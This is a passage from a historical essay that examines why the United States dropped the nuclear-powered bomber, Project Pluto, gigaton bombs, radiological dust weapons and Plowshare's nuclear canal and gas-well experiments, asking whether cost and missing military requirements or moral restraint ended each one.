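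Steadier management might well have put a nuclear aircraft into the air, but it is much less likely to have produced one worth using in the 1960s. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Joint Committee knew that the aircraft promised for 1963 would not be fit for combat. It would have been slow and subsonic, and its appeal was that it would fly before the Soviet Union had one.

That race was partly imaginary. On 1 December 1958, *Aviation Week* published a false report of a Soviet nuclear bomber, with an editorial accusing American leaders of "technical timidity" and "penny pinching". Time's *Armed Forces* reported that the Pentagon was sceptical even then. *Aviation Week* now says the story was based on a hoax and helped extend funding for a few more years.

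The budget history only partly supports that. Eisenhower had already authorised $150 million a year in February 1958, according to Waid. The Defense Department had turned down flight tests by 27 November, four days before the date on the magazine, and did not reverse that decision. In February 1959 the Joint Committee complained that the $150 million was paying for a "holding operation". The scare may have helped keep that operation going until 1961, but it did not bring a flight any closer. The B-36 flights had attracted the attention of Soviet weapons planners, and the CIA history calls this the most significant consequence of the American efforts.

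### Crashes and the Idaho base

Officials worried about crashes from the beginning. The Lexington group warned in 1948 that "the site of a crash will be uninhabitable". When the B-36 carried its reactor, the crew switched the reactor on only at cruising altitude and over thinly populated country. A second aircraft followed with parachutists who could seal off the wreckage if the plane crashed.

In 1957 safety staff in Idaho tested what a fire would do to reactor fuel. They hung a used fuel element over a pool of burning jet fuel for two hours, and it stayed almost intact. They then put the reactor fuel in an electric furnace, where it melted within ninety seconds. The wind changed and carried caesium-137 back over another part of the site, though in amounts barely above normal background. The same staff could stop General Electric's engine tests in unsuitable weather, and they limited radiation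 exposure outside the site to a tenth of what the company wanted to allow. The Air Force thought them far too cautious and appealed unsuccessfully to another AEC office.

The AEC agreed in 1952 to let the Air Force use its Idaho station as a flight-test base. Five years later a Defense Department review group advised against it because of the contamination hazard, while the Air Force still thought limited flights under strict control would be safe. In December 1957 a committee on hazards advised that during peacetime testing no aircraft should fly over the continental United States with its reactor in a state that could release much radioactivity in a crash. It recommended that test flights take place over the ocean, from a coast or an island. The AEC's commissioners voted unanimously in December 1958 to keep the flights away from Idaho and every other AEC site.

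This was a deliberate decision, made for the sake of other people, and it cost money. The Air Force had spent about $780,000 on plans and designs for the base, and the AEC had nearly finished an $8 million hangar there that never housed an aircraft. The AEC's general manager later wrote that the risks had "more than outweighed" the money already spent.

But the refusal did not stop the aircraft. The Defense Department had already rejected flight tests the month before. York put off all flight plans in July 1959, and the AEC did not formally notify the Pentagon of its vote until September. York must have known about the crash hazard, since the hazards committee had reported to the Defense Department, but that committee had proposed another place to fly. In 1960 the Air Force still planned to test an aircraft on the ground in Idaho and then haul it overland to the coast. That February the Pentagon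 was aiming for a flight in the mid-1960s and planning to find an acceptable base.

In his message to Congress of 28 March 1961, Kennedy called the possibility of a "militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future" very remote and gave no safety reason for stopping the work. Eisenhower had already proposed in his last budget, that January, to halve the work and keep only one of the two engines. Kennedy stopped work on both engines and moved research on reactors and heat-resistant materials to the Atomic Energy Commission's budget.

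### Why this counts as abandonment

The nuclear-powered aircraft fails the test of feasibility because, although engineers could probably have built one that could take off, nobody knew how to build one that would do its job in service. Many powerful people wanted it, including Air Force generals and members of Congress, but by June 1959 the Joint Chiefs could no longer name a military requirement for it, and ballistic missiles were becoming a substitute.

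Most of the aircraft's weight problem came from protecting people from radiation, but this doesn't count as restraint, because the heavy shield was there to protect the Air Force's own crew.

Removing the danger to outsiders would have allowed the Idaho base, reduced interruptions to testing and made the direct cycle easier to choose. But it would not have made the fuel run hotter or the crew's shield lighter. At the start of 1961, 5 percent would have been a generous estimate of the chance that a nuclear bomber would ever enter regular service. Even if making it harmless to people on the ground had doubled that chance, the increase would have been only 5 percentage points. Maas is right that officials worried about the risks, but even without that worry, the aircraft would almost certainly never have entered regular service.

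It is harder to say what would have happened if the engineers had succeeded. The Air Force's 1955 requirement called for bombers based deep inside the United States, but the committee on hazards did not want even a test aircraft flying over the country. If a fleet of these bombers had taken off and landed there for years, at least one of them would surely have crashed. Someone would have had to choose between the mission and the safety of the people under the flight path, but the aircraft was never developed far enough to force that choice.

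No country has put a crewed nuclear aircraft into service. Russia has tested a nuclear-powered missile, which doesn't need shielding for a crew.

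## No military requirement and the weapons called too terrible to build

Project Pluto, Edward Teller's gigaton bombs and weapons for scattering radioactive dust all lacked a firm customer in the armed forces. In the American system, that is usually enough to end a weapon, whether or not anybody objects to it. Pluto was a nuclear-powered missile that the United States was developing in the early 1960s. Its engine worked as the designers had promised, but the government cancelled the missile six weeks after the engine first ran at full power. People have since said that Pluto was too terrible to build, and they tell similar stories about the other two. All three did horrify some of the people who knew about them at the time.

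### How a missing requirement stops the money

A weapons laboratory can invent a weapon and show that it works with fairly small amounts of research money. Flight tests and production cost many times more, and the members of Congress who vote on that money want to know who will use the weapon. They can learn this from a military requirement, and without one the money usually runs out just as costs rise.

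A weapon can go undeployed for lack of a military requirement even if nobody argues against it, because officials who don't want it can keep quiet. Its supporters may also get stuck, because the armed forces want flight data before they state a requirement and Congress wants a requirement before it pays for flights. Pluto was in roughly that position in July 1964, when Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that studies of the complete missile were about to stall for lack of flight data. Flight tests would have cost between $200 million and $500 million.

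A stated military requirement is good evidence that someone with power wanted a technology, but the lack of one is harder to interpret. Officials might say "there is no requirement" about a weapon that sickened them, and they would say the same about one that duplicated something they already had.

### How the Pluto engine worked

A ramjet is a jet engine with no compressor or turbine. At about three times the speed of sound, the missile's motion compresses the air entering the inlet, so the engine only has to heat the air and let it expand out of the back. A ramjet can't start from rest, so Pluto would have needed rocket boosters to get it up to speed. The air passed straight through the reactor core, as it did in General Electric's aircraft engine. Pluto's core had about 27,000 narrow channels for the air, according to Parsch (2003) in *Vought SLAM (Pluto)*.

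At that speed, compression alone heats the incoming air to more than 1,000°F (540°C). The reactor walls had to be much hotter, at 2,200°F (1,200°C) or more. Metals used in earlier reactors would have melted or lost their strength, and graphite, which engineers were using in nuclear rockets, oxidises quickly in hot air. That left beryllium oxide, a ceramic that survives the heat but is very brittle. The project spent much of its money making the ceramic tougher and finding ways to hold the core together in rough air. The Coors Porcelain Company of Colorado made the ceramic parts for a reactor with nearly half a million pencil-shaped fuel elements.

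Because Pluto had no crew, it needed only a few thousand pounds of shielding to protect its electronics and bombs, while the nuclear bomber needed more than 100,000 pounds. Pluto would also fly only once, so its reactor had to last only about a day.

The first test reactor ran for a few seconds on 14 May 1961. A larger one, light enough to fly, reached full power in May 1964. To imitate supersonic flight on the ground, the operators stored about a million pounds of compressed air in 25 miles of oil-well pipe, heated it by passing it over 14 million steel balls, and blew it through the reactor at roughly a ton per second.

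Everyone agrees that the engine worked, but accounts of this run differ on the date and the reactor's power, as they do on the project's cost. Parsch dates the run to 20 May and Air & Space Forces Magazine to 22 May. The magazine gives the power as 600 megawatts, while the Nevada National Security Site reports 513. The higher figure may be what the reactor could produce in principle.

The missile existed only as a design. Parsch describes one version, nearly 27 metres long, that would have carried up to 26 hydrogen bombs. It could have circled far from the Soviet Union until ordered to attack, then dropped to about 1,000 feet and ejected its bombs one by one over their targets. At that height its sonic boom would have wrecked ordinary buildings. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that 100 such missiles would cost less than $1 billion and match the striking power of sixty submarines armed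 with the Navy's Polaris ballistic missiles.

### Why the government cancelled Pluto

The successful test gave Congress a reason to stop paying. In April 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supported the missile, had refused to fund another reactor in an attempt to make the Pentagon either commit to flight tests within a year or give up. The Pentagon preferred to continue research at about $20 million a year. On 11 June the House Appropriations Committee reported that the May run had proved that the reactor worked, but that there was still no "military system or requirement" for it and no reason for further work. The committee allowed $1 million to mothball the project.

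Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, could have saved Pluto by stating a military requirement for it. But he thought the existing missiles, especially the intercontinental ballistic missiles and Polaris, would be safe from attack for a long time, and he generally described improved systems as unnecessary and wasteful. Representative Melvin Price replied that the Pentagon had told Congress year after year that it needed a fast, low-flying aircraft, with or without a crew. "So they do have a requirement for it," Price said, whether or not they stated it officially.

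Price and McNamara both had a point. At 2,300 miles an hour, Pluto would have taken almost two and a half hours to cover 5,500 miles, compared with about half an hour for a ballistic missile. Parsch thinks it would have been slow and vulnerable by comparison, while the magazine insisted that no existing defence could stop it. The best argument for Pluto was that it offered insurance, since a Soviet defence against ballistic missiles might not have worked against a missile flying at treetop height. But it could not have entered service before 1970, and by 1964 the United States already had 950 Minuteman missiles in operation or on order.

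Later accounts give a different explanation. Vought's *SLAM*, a history page about the company that designed the missile, says the Defense and State Departments ended the programme "as 'being too provocative'". It adds that many people believed an American missile with no known defence would compel the Soviet Union to build one too. It doesn't give a source for the quoted phrase. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* gives the same explanation and also cites the arrival of ballistic missiles and the danger to allies. Parsch lists Vought's website among his main sources, so these later accounts may not be independent of one another.

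Air & Space Forces Magazine's long article of July 1964 doesn't mention provocation, and it presents the trouble Pluto would cause Soviet defence planners as a reason to build it. This is only moderate evidence against the later story about provocation, because the magazine supported the missile and went to press before the final decision, and diplomats may have objected in secret. But even if Vought is right, giving up a missile so that an enemy won't build one is self-protection rather than restraint.

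The danger to allies is more relevant. The Nevada site's factsheet reports that some in the military, whom it doesn't identify, worried that Pluto would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate people along its flight path" before it dropped any bombs. Sources also disagree about how much the exhaust would have harmed people on the ground. Parsch describes a continuous trail of highly radioactive dust. Theodore Merkle, who led the reactor work, argued that there would be too little fallout to cause serious concern, and the magazine reported a similar claim. Merkle was not impartial, but the missile could have cruised at 35,000 feet until it neared Soviet defences, which would have spared allies the worst of the sonic boom. It would also have flown its mission only in a nuclear war, when fallout from the bombs would have been a much greater danger.

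The missile would have had to be tested in peacetime, and nobody could fly it over land. The best option was to fly it over American territory in the Pacific and then drop it, with its reactor, into the ocean. According to Parsch, nobody had a satisfactory answer for what to do if a test missile went out of control. This must have made a flight programme less attractive, and safety needs may have added to its cost. The testing problem is the most plausible way that concern for outsiders could have affected the outcome.

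Pluto's danger to people outside the Soviet Union probably had little effect on its cancellation. The engine was feasible and the missile may well have been, and Merkle, Price and others wanted it badly. But McNamara had shown little interest in new strategic weapons for three years, including ones that wouldn't have exposed anyone to radiation. If Pluto had been harmless to everyone outside the Soviet Union, the Joint Committee might have got its flight tests, but McNamara would still have had a substitute that was faster and already in service. Perhaps the chance of deployment at the start of 1964 would have been 10 percent instead of 5. Those numbers are guesses, but evidence for a much larger gap is hard to find. Pluto therefore counts as abandonment, though less clearly than the nuclear bomber does.

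### Teller's gigaton bombs

Ten years earlier, Teller had proposed weapons far more destructive than Pluto. In July 1954 he spoke to the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the AEC, about "the possibility of much bigger bangs". His laboratory at Livermore was working on Gnomon, a bomb of 1,000 megatons, and Sundial, a bomb of 10,000 megatons that would use Gnomon as its trigger. That spring, Livermore's only hydrogen bomb in the year's Pacific tests had been a dud, and the AEC had cancelled a second one based on the same principle.

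*In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the committee's reactions from the minutes. James Fisk, a physicist, wanted to know how much of the laboratory's effort was going into the 10,000-megaton bomb. The chairman, I. I. Rabi, thought the talk was "an advertising stunt, and not to be taken too seriously". Of the three men mentioned here, only Walter Whitman, a chemical engineer, seems to have been thinking about the bomb's victims. He was shocked, and said that a bomb of that size "would contaminate the earth".

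Norris Bradbury, who directed the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, complained to the same committee that weapon designers worked without knowing what anybody wanted. He asked for definite specifications of the weapons most useful to the armed forces. He thought the development of bombs for destroying cities and bases was more or less complete once the laboratories could routinely make a 3-megaton warhead that was easy to deliver.

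Despite these objections, Livermore worked on Gnomon for several more years and had produced at least forty reports on it by March 1955. The surviving papers don't show why the prototype test planned for 1956 never took place. Wellerstein obtained a few of the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government had blacked out nearly every word. A scientist who had known Teller well told Wellerstein that Teller was serious about the 10,000-megaton bomb "until the next enthusiasm took over".

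Rabi had already made a moral argument against a large bomb and lost. In 1949 he and Enrico Fermi wrote that the hydrogen bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and recommended against building it. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, many powerful people wanted a response, and three years later the United States exploded a 10-megaton hydrogen device. His objection failed against a weapon that had strong support, so it would be odd to credit moral objections with stopping Sundial, which hardly anyone outside Livermore wanted.

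### Why very large bombs add little

The military case against such bombs is partly geometry. Since the radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the yield,

*area = constant × yield^(2/3)*

According to Wellerstein, a 10-megaton bomb exploded at the best height does medium damage out to 9.4 miles, an area of about 280 square miles. A 100-megaton bomb does the same out to 20.3 miles, an area of about 1,290 square miles. Ten of the smaller bombs have the same total yield as the larger one, but would damage nearly 2,800 square miles if set far enough apart not to overlap. In general, splitting a given yield among *n* bombs multiplies the damaged area by the cube root of *n*. If the rule held at such yields, a thousand separate one-megaton bombs would damage roughly ten times the area that a single gigaton bomb would.

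Weight rises roughly in proportion to yield. In 1958 Livermore was offering the Air Force a 60-megaton bomb weighing 25,000 pounds. At the same ratio, Gnomon would have weighed over 400,000 pounds, about nine times the largest load a B-52 bomber could carry, and Sundial over 4 million pounds. Teller kept a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard in his wartime office, with a delivery method for each. For the largest he had jokingly written "Backyard", since it would probably have killed everyone on Earth and there was no point in carrying it anywhere.

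The cube-root argument is weaker for some targets. If the target is a single missile base and the bomber's aim is poor, planners care less about the area a bomb destroys than about how far off it can land and still destroy the target (Wellerstein, 2021, *The possibility of bigger bangs*). Even then, ten times the yield only doubles the permitted error. The Defense Department also believed privately that very large bombs were much better at destroying deep bunkers.

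Heat travels further than blast. A 1963 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton bomb exploded 45 kilometres up could start fires across a circle 800 kilometres wide, an area about the size of France. But a thousand 10-megaton bombs, with the same total yield, could damage a larger area, about 700,000 square kilometres, by blast alone.

### Generals who wanted a 60-megaton bomb

In 1957 General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, made a somewhat smaller bomb, of 60 megatons, the command's top priority. Thomas Murray, one of the five AEC commissioners, asked President Eisenhower directly whether such a weapon was compatible with "moral law". Eisenhower ordered a study. The officials who did it saw no moral difference between large bombs and other weapons of mass destruction, but concluded that developing this one was probably "not appropriate", largely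 because they expected bad publicity at home and abroad.

That is better evidence of restraint than anything in the story of Gnomon and Sundial. Murray's appeal led to the study, and officials who didn't share his worry advised against the bomb because other people would share it. But Strategic Air Command kept asking for the bomb and expected a test in 1958, until Eisenhower's 15-megaton cap on that year's tests ruled it out.

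Early in 1958 the Air Force also asked about bombs of between 100 and 1,000 megatons, the largest of which would match Gnomon. Its staff concluded that a 1,000-megaton bomb might be feasible but was not desirable, because lethal radioactivity "might not be contained within the confines of an enemy state" and even testing the bomb might be impractical. The worry about radioactivity may reflect concern for neighbouring countries, for allied and American forces, or for the United States itself. The internal history that Wellerstein quotes doesn't specify which. In April 1959 the Air Force's senior council decided to postpone taking a position.

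In March 1963, over a year after the Soviet Union tested the Tsar Bomba, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a formal requirement for a bomb of the highest yield that a B-52 could carry. The AEC thought it could deliver one of 50 megatons, or perhaps 65, from 1966. The requirement was issued despite horror at such weapons, and even though the White House had publicly denounced the Soviet bomb and its spokesmen had called bombs of that kind militarily pointless. But the American bomb was not built. Later that year the Kennedy administration chose the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ruled out full-scale tests of very large bombs, and McNamara told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in them.

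In about February 1964 the Joint Chiefs still wanted to drop a dummy of an even larger bomb from a B-52, as a step toward adding the real weapon to the stockpile. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg wrote in his journal that an official named Howard had read their reasons and thought they did not make a good case for an offensive weapon. Howard proposed justifying the drop instead as preparation for testing what such a bomb would do if used against the United States.

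Wellerstein concludes that the two superpowers gave up very large bombs because they were harder to use and made the arms race look ridiculous in a way that thousands of smaller ones did not. The concern about appearances seems to have had some influence on the 60-megaton bomb. He concludes that shock at the megatonnage was not the reason. The United States still built about 500 copies of a 25-megaton bomb, and in 1960 its stockpile amounted to some 20,000 megatons, equal to two Sundials.

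The test gives a fairly clear answer for Gnomon and Sundial, despite the blacked-out reports. A gigaton explosion may have been feasible, but no aircraft could have carried the bomb. Teller wanted it and the Air Force was briefly interested, but no service is known to have stated a requirement for it. Smaller bombs were an excellent substitute. Whitman's objection and the Air Force's worry about fallout are both on record, but neither can be shown to have ended the work. Nobody has built such a bomb since, as one would expect of a weapon with so little use.

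### Radioactive dust

People at the top of the American nuclear programme were evidently willing to consider very unpleasant ideas. In the spring of 1943, when nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would be ready in time for the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi discussed poisoning German food with radioactive strontium. Oppenheimer wrote to Fermi that it wasn't practical unless "we can poison food sufficient to kill a half a million men". ACHRE, a presidential committee set up in the 1990s to investigate American radiation experiments, found that the idea seems to have been dropped as impractical. The New York Sun's *In Cold War, U.S. Eyed Radiological Weapon To Kill Enemies* reports that in 1948 the Army's leaders approved a study of whether radioactive poisons could be used to assassinate "important individuals".

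The main military aim was to contaminate ground so that an enemy could not use it. Between 1949 and 1952, the Army's Chemical Corps carried out 65 field tests at Dugway in the Utah desert, scattering radioactive tantalum as dust, small particles and pellets. The tantalum totaled about 13,000 curies. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) A working weapon would have needed millions of curies per square mile, so all the tests together used about a hundredth of what one square mile required, and possibly much less.

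Anyone designing such a weapon faces an awkward choice of material. An isotope that decays quickly is intensely radioactive but doesn't keep, while one that decays slowly keeps well but gives off less radiation per gram. Tantalum-182 has a half-life of 117 days. The share left after a year in storage is

*(1/2)^(365 ÷ 117) ≈ 0.12*

so a stockpile would lose nearly nine-tenths of its strength every year, and somebody would have to keep replacing it.

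The replacements would have had to come from reactors, where the government gave priority to making plutonium for nuclear bombs. In *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, the researcher Sarah Bidgood explains that only one American reactor, at the Hanford plutonium works, could make tantalum-182 at the time. According to ACHRE, the tantalum for the Utah tests came from Oak Ridge in Tennessee, so Hanford was presumably needed only for the far larger amounts that a weapon would require.

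The Chemical Corps planned a test of 100,000 curies for 1953 and larger ones after that, but the government cancelled the whole test programme that year. ACHRE says the reasons are not entirely clear but points to two. The next stage needed expensive new production plants just as military budgets were falling at the end of the Korean War. By then, only the Chemical Corps was still strongly interested, which left the programme open to questions about whether it met any unique military need. This is close to what happened to Pluto, though without a public fight in Congress.

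In the fullest study of the subject, published in 2020, Potter and colleagues, including Bidgood, compare the American programme with its Soviet counterpart. They blame technical difficulties, the declining military value of radiological weapons next to nuclear and chemical ones, and poor American intelligence about Soviet work, which meant that Washington saw no rival to keep up with. In a later book covering five countries, Potter and colleagues also stress bureaucratic in-fighting.

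Some Soviet scientists proposed radiological weapons in 1941 without success. Serious work started only between 1948 and 1950, after Soviet intelligence had learned of the American programme. The Soviet designs included warheads and cluster munitions, but they spread the radioactive material poorly, and the tests injured some of the people who carried them out. By 1958 the senior officials who had backed the weapons had died or left office, the Americans had stopped, and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs. The Soviet programme faded out too. Potter and colleagues give the loss of senior backers much more weight in explaining the end of the Soviet programme than that of the American one, which never had backers of comparable rank.

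Bidgood describes Americans who opposed radiological weapons on moral grounds, calling them "insidious" and comparing them to poison gas. Supporters replied that an army could warn people to leave before it contaminated an area, which might make radioactive dust more humane than bombing. But she finds this debate much more limited than the one about nuclear weapons, partly because the radiological programme never got far enough for anyone to decide how to use its weapons.

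Concern about the public changed how the Chemical Corps ran its tests, but would not have stopped them. A safety panel worried about radioactive dust blowing off the test range but approved the tests anyway, and its chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was greatly disappointed when the government cancelled them. To avoid alarming the public, officials said almost nothing about the tests. A briefing for President Truman warned of an "adverse public reaction" if people learned of them too early, and Hamilton worried that some of Utah's many uranium prospectors might wander onto the site with Geiger counters. Most Americans knew nothing of the field tests until 1993, forty years after the programme ended, so public protest cannot have ended it.

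It makes little sense to ask what would have happened if this weapon had been harmless, since its whole purpose was contamination. There is no sign on either side that anyone who objected on moral grounds helped end it. The weapon was feasible on a small scale but not yet in useful quantities, and its supporters were too weak to get new plants built. The hydrogen bomb was also a powerful substitute, because it can destroy its target and spread fallout. Moral distaste may have helped keep other services from taking an interest, but nobody has shown that it did. On the present evidence, both programmes were abandoned.

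No country is known to have put radiological weapons into its arsenal since, and no treaty bans them. If the superpowers lost interest mainly because they had nuclear weapons, countries without nuclear weapons should have been more tempted. A little evidence suggests that they were. Iraq, which never had a nuclear bomb, produced and tested a radiological one, and two of Bidgood's colleagues have speculated that North Korea may have been interested before it had a full nuclear arsenal. But Iraq also gave the weapon up, which suggests that radioactive dust was a poor weapon even for a government without nuclear weapons.

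## Cost and the use of nuclear explosions for canals and natural gas

Project Plowshare, a civilian programme, needed its nuclear explosions to dig a canal more cheaply than ordinary machinery could, or to free natural gas that somebody would buy, but they did neither. Pell recounts that in 1976 an official of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the programme from the AEC, called nuclear gas wells "not commercially attractive". Fear of radioactivity added to the costs and helped keep the gas off the market, so what looks like abandonment for commercial reasons may have been restraint acting through cost.

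### How a buried explosion digs a hole or opens a gas well

In February 1957 scientists met at Livermore to discuss peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024) describes ideas from those years, including reversing rivers, melting ice packs and cutting a 160-mile canal through Israel's Negev desert with 520 explosions. Teller offered to move mountains for anyone who would "drop us a card".

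The appeal of nuclear explosives was their cheap energy. In 1964 the AEC estimated that a 100-kiloton explosive would cost $450,000, or $4.50 per ton of TNT equivalent.

A fairly shallow underground explosion throws out earth and leaves a crater. The Sedan test of July 1962 set off 104 kilotons under the Nevada desert and moved 6.5 million cubic yards of earth, leaving a crater 330 feet deep and 1,280 feet across. At the AEC's price, the explosive would have cost about seven cents per cubic yard. But the wind carried detectable fallout as far as Illinois, and radioactive iodine appeared in milk in Utah.

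To open a gas well, the explosive has to be buried much deeper. The explosion vaporises the surrounding rock, and the hot gas pushes out a roughly spherical cavity until its pressure no longer exceeds the weight of the rock above. Molten rock collects at the bottom and hardens into a glass, which traps most of the radioactive material with a high melting point, according to the DOE Office of Legacy Management's *Rulison, Colorado, Site*. The cavity's roof then collapses, leaving a tall column of rubble, called a chimney, surrounded by cracked rock.

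GAO's *Progress and Problems in Developing Nuclear and Other Experimental Techniques*, a review from 1974, explains that this in effect turns a well several inches wide into one several hundred feet wide. For steady flow through uniform rock,

*flow = constant ÷ ln(drainage radius ÷ well radius)*

Gas flow into a well is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the distance from which the well draws gas divided by the well's radius. Suppose that distance is 1,500 feet. For a well with a radius of 3 inches, the logarithm is 8.7. If cracks from a nuclear explosion effectively widen the radius to 300 feet, the logarithm falls to 1.6, so a well 1,200 times as wide produces only about five times as much gas. AEC records show a similar increase, with the first two nuclear wells recovering at least five times as much gas as ordinary wells nearby. If the cracks closed and left only a cavity with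 a radius of 80 feet, the flow would drop to about three times that of the ordinary well.

### The canal across Central America

The first major project Plowshare's supporters hoped to build was a sea-level canal, without locks, between the Atlantic and the Pacific. *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* (1964), an engineering study of nine routes, estimated that nuclear explosives could cut the cost of digging by as much as 90 percent and the total cost by about 65 percent. In September 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million for a commission to study the canal. The commission looked at routes through Panama, Colombia, Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

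The savings depended on a row of explosives leaving a ditch that was deep enough for ships and needed no further digging. An Army engineer recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the scientists "knew nothing about this" and that the engineers raised it as soon as they arrived.

The other difficulty was fallout, which the study suggested might force up to 30,000 people to leave the area. Even that estimate depended on planners predicting where the fallout would go, and the Nevada tests gave little reason to think they could. One test, Palanquin, threw radioactive debris about 2,500 metres above its crater. The debris nearly drifted into Canada, and crossing the border could have breached the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

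In its 1970 final report, the commission advised against basing any decision about the canal on nuclear digging becoming available. Time reported that it recommended digging a 36-mile sea-level canal by ordinary means, ten miles west of the existing one, but that canal was never built either. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* says the study had found that traffic would not exceed the existing canal's capacity until 1995.

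Critics accused the commission of wasting millions of dollars on a foregone conclusion. *Navigating High Modernism*, a history of its work, argues that it largely did the difficult job it had been given. The Environment & Society Portal reports that the commission considered nuclear digging technically unproven, but thought the political obstacles could probably be overcome if the technique worked.

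On that account, the nuclear canal was mostly a case of abandonment. The test ban did hinder the tests that might have proved the technique, and moving 30,000 people would have used up some of the savings. A harmless explosive would have made the canal more tempting, but the engineers would still have had to show that it could dig a usable ditch, and the government had 25 years before it needed a new canal.

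### Three attempts to free natural gas

The gas programme had more eager customers. By the early 1970s the United States was running short of natural gas, and the Federal Power Commission expected the shortage to grow. Rock under Colorado, Utah and Wyoming held an estimated 600 trillion cubic feet of gas, about 25 times the country's annual production. But the rock was so dense that little gas flowed into an ordinary well.

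The AEC spent about $34 million on the idea up to 1973, and private firms spent about $46 million. The Austral Oil Company of Houston, the main private partner in the Rulison experiment, ran an advertisement thanking the local community. In it, the company's head promised to produce gas "safely and economically", according to CPR News' *Remember the First Time Colorado Tried Fracking With a Nuclear Bomb* (2019).

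The table sets out the three experiments. Its data on the gas that Rio Blanco produced come from *Project Rio Blanco* (Ballou, 1976), a Livermore report.

| | Gasbuggy | Rulison | Rio Blanco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 December 1967 | 10 September 1969 | 17 May 1973 |
| State | New Mexico | Colorado | Colorado |
| Depth | About 4,200 feet | 8,425 feet | 5,840, 6,230 and 6,690 feet |
| Yield | 29 kilotons | 43 kilotons | Three explosives of 30 kilotons |
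| Cost | $5.7 million | $8 million | $8.4 million |
| Industry's share | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| Gas expected beforehand | 3.7 billion cubic feet | 1.7 to 7.1 billion | 20 to 25 billion |
| Estimate after testing | 0.9 billion cubic feet | 2 to 6 billion | No comparable figure |
| Gas produced | About 450 million cubic feet by September 1972 | 455 million in 107 days | 27 million from the lowest cavity in six days; the top one also produced gas |
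| Contamination | Tritium in the gas | Tritium in the gas | Tritium and krypton-85 in the gas; traces of caesium-137 and strontium-90 in the water |
| Sources | GAO; Distillations; Pell | GAO; DOE Office of Legacy Management; Pell | GAO; Ballou |

Several accounts give different yields, with 40 kilotons for Rulison and 33 kilotons for each Rio Blanco explosive. GAO's cost figures leave out the nuclear material and the pay of federal employees.

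### What Rulison's gas was worth

Rulison shows how far the experiments were from paying for themselves. Pell reports that the well produced nearly 6 million cubic metres in one month, which is about 212 million cubic feet. In 1969 gas sold for an average of 17 cents per thousand cubic feet at the wellhead, according to the official series *U.S. Natural Gas Wellhead Price* (2008). So the month's gas would have been worth

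*212,000 × $0.17 ≈ $36,000*

The contract put the cost of the experiment at $6.5 million. Earning $36,000 a month, the well would have needed 15 years to recover that. The final cost is uncertain. GAO gives $8 million, Distillations gives nearly $11 million, and Pell says Austral paid almost double the original estimate. The well would have needed about 25 years to recover $11 million.

Even that is too optimistic, because the flow didn't last. Over the other 77 days of testing, the well produced gas at less than half the rate of that one month. After the tests, the participants estimated that it would eventually produce a total of 2 to 6 billion cubic feet, which would have been worth between $340,000 and $1 million at the 1969 price. Gas prices rose sharply in the 1970s, but even at the 1979 price of $1.18, 6 billion cubic feet would have brought in only $7.1 million, spread over many years.

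The sum leaves out the cost of running the well and of cleaning the gas, which contained carbon dioxide. It may also make the method look worse than it would have been in routine use. Rulison was an experiment, with costs that a routine well would not have had, and its single explosive opened up less than a quarter of the gas-bearing rock. AEC officials told GAO that they had never expected single explosives to pay. The sum also assumes that Austral could sell the gas, but the operators burned all of it at the site.

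### Why nobody sold the gas

The main obstacle was the tritium, which no filter could remove. A Livermore study found that about 99 percent of a well's radioactivity would come out in the first year's gas, and that a household burning that gas, diluted with ordinary gas, would receive a radiation dose of less than 1 percent of what it gets from natural background. The study was not independent, but AEC officials said that studies for the Environmental Protection Agency supported it.

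The diluted gas would probably have met the safety standards, but AEC rules required a licence to use radioactive material, and the AEC would have had to change them to exempt households. Pell writes that the AEC would not permit Austral to sell the gas, but GAO reported at the time that the AEC had neither allowed nor refused the sale, because nobody had applied. Austral and two gas companies planned to apply, but an official of one of them told GAO that it would wait until commercial production looked imminent. The official also described the results from Rio Blanco as disappointing.

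No company ever offered the gas to customers, so it is unknown whether they would have refused it. Distillations writes that the public "wasn't buying" even after officials had declared the gas safe, but this can only describe attitudes. Officials expected a poor reception. The Energy Research and Development Administration's representative, who dismissed the economics of nuclear wells at the 1976 conference, also said there that public acceptance "has never been favorable and is downright hostile at this time".

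### Why Rio Blanco's cavities did not join

At Rio Blanco the designers tried to reach more of the rock by stacking three explosives in one well and firing them together. They expected a single chimney about 1,400 feet high. The gaps between the explosives were 390 and 460 feet. The designers predicted that cracks would reach 266 feet from each explosive, so the cracked zones should have overlapped.

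Testing began in November 1973, and the operators stopped it within a week, partly because the pressure was falling fast. Gas was coming only from the top chimney. (Pell says that chimney was empty, but GAO and Ballou agree that it was the one producing.) Ballou gives three pieces of evidence that the chimneys had not joined. The empty space underground was the right size for one explosion. The amount of krypton-85, which fission produces, matched one explosion rather than three. The designers had also marked each explosive with a different stable gas, and almost none of the marker gas from the lower two came up.

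Livermore then paid $1.7 million for a slanting well meant to reach the middle chimney. A steering tool failed, so the drillers aimed for the bottom chimney. At most 0.12 percent of the gas they got from the bottom chimney came from the middle one. Rock samples from the new well contained few cracks, so the useful cracks probably extended less than about 180 feet (55 metres) from the explosive. Two zones of that size could not have bridged a gap of 390 feet. This may be why the chimneys failed to join, but the samples came from only two short stretches of one well, and Ballou still called the failure unexplained.

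The site was also a bad choice. Gas flowed through the rock around the top chimney at only a tenth to a sixth of the predicted rate. Ballou wrote that if Livermore had known this in 1972, "this project would not have been executed there".

### The case for a few more tests

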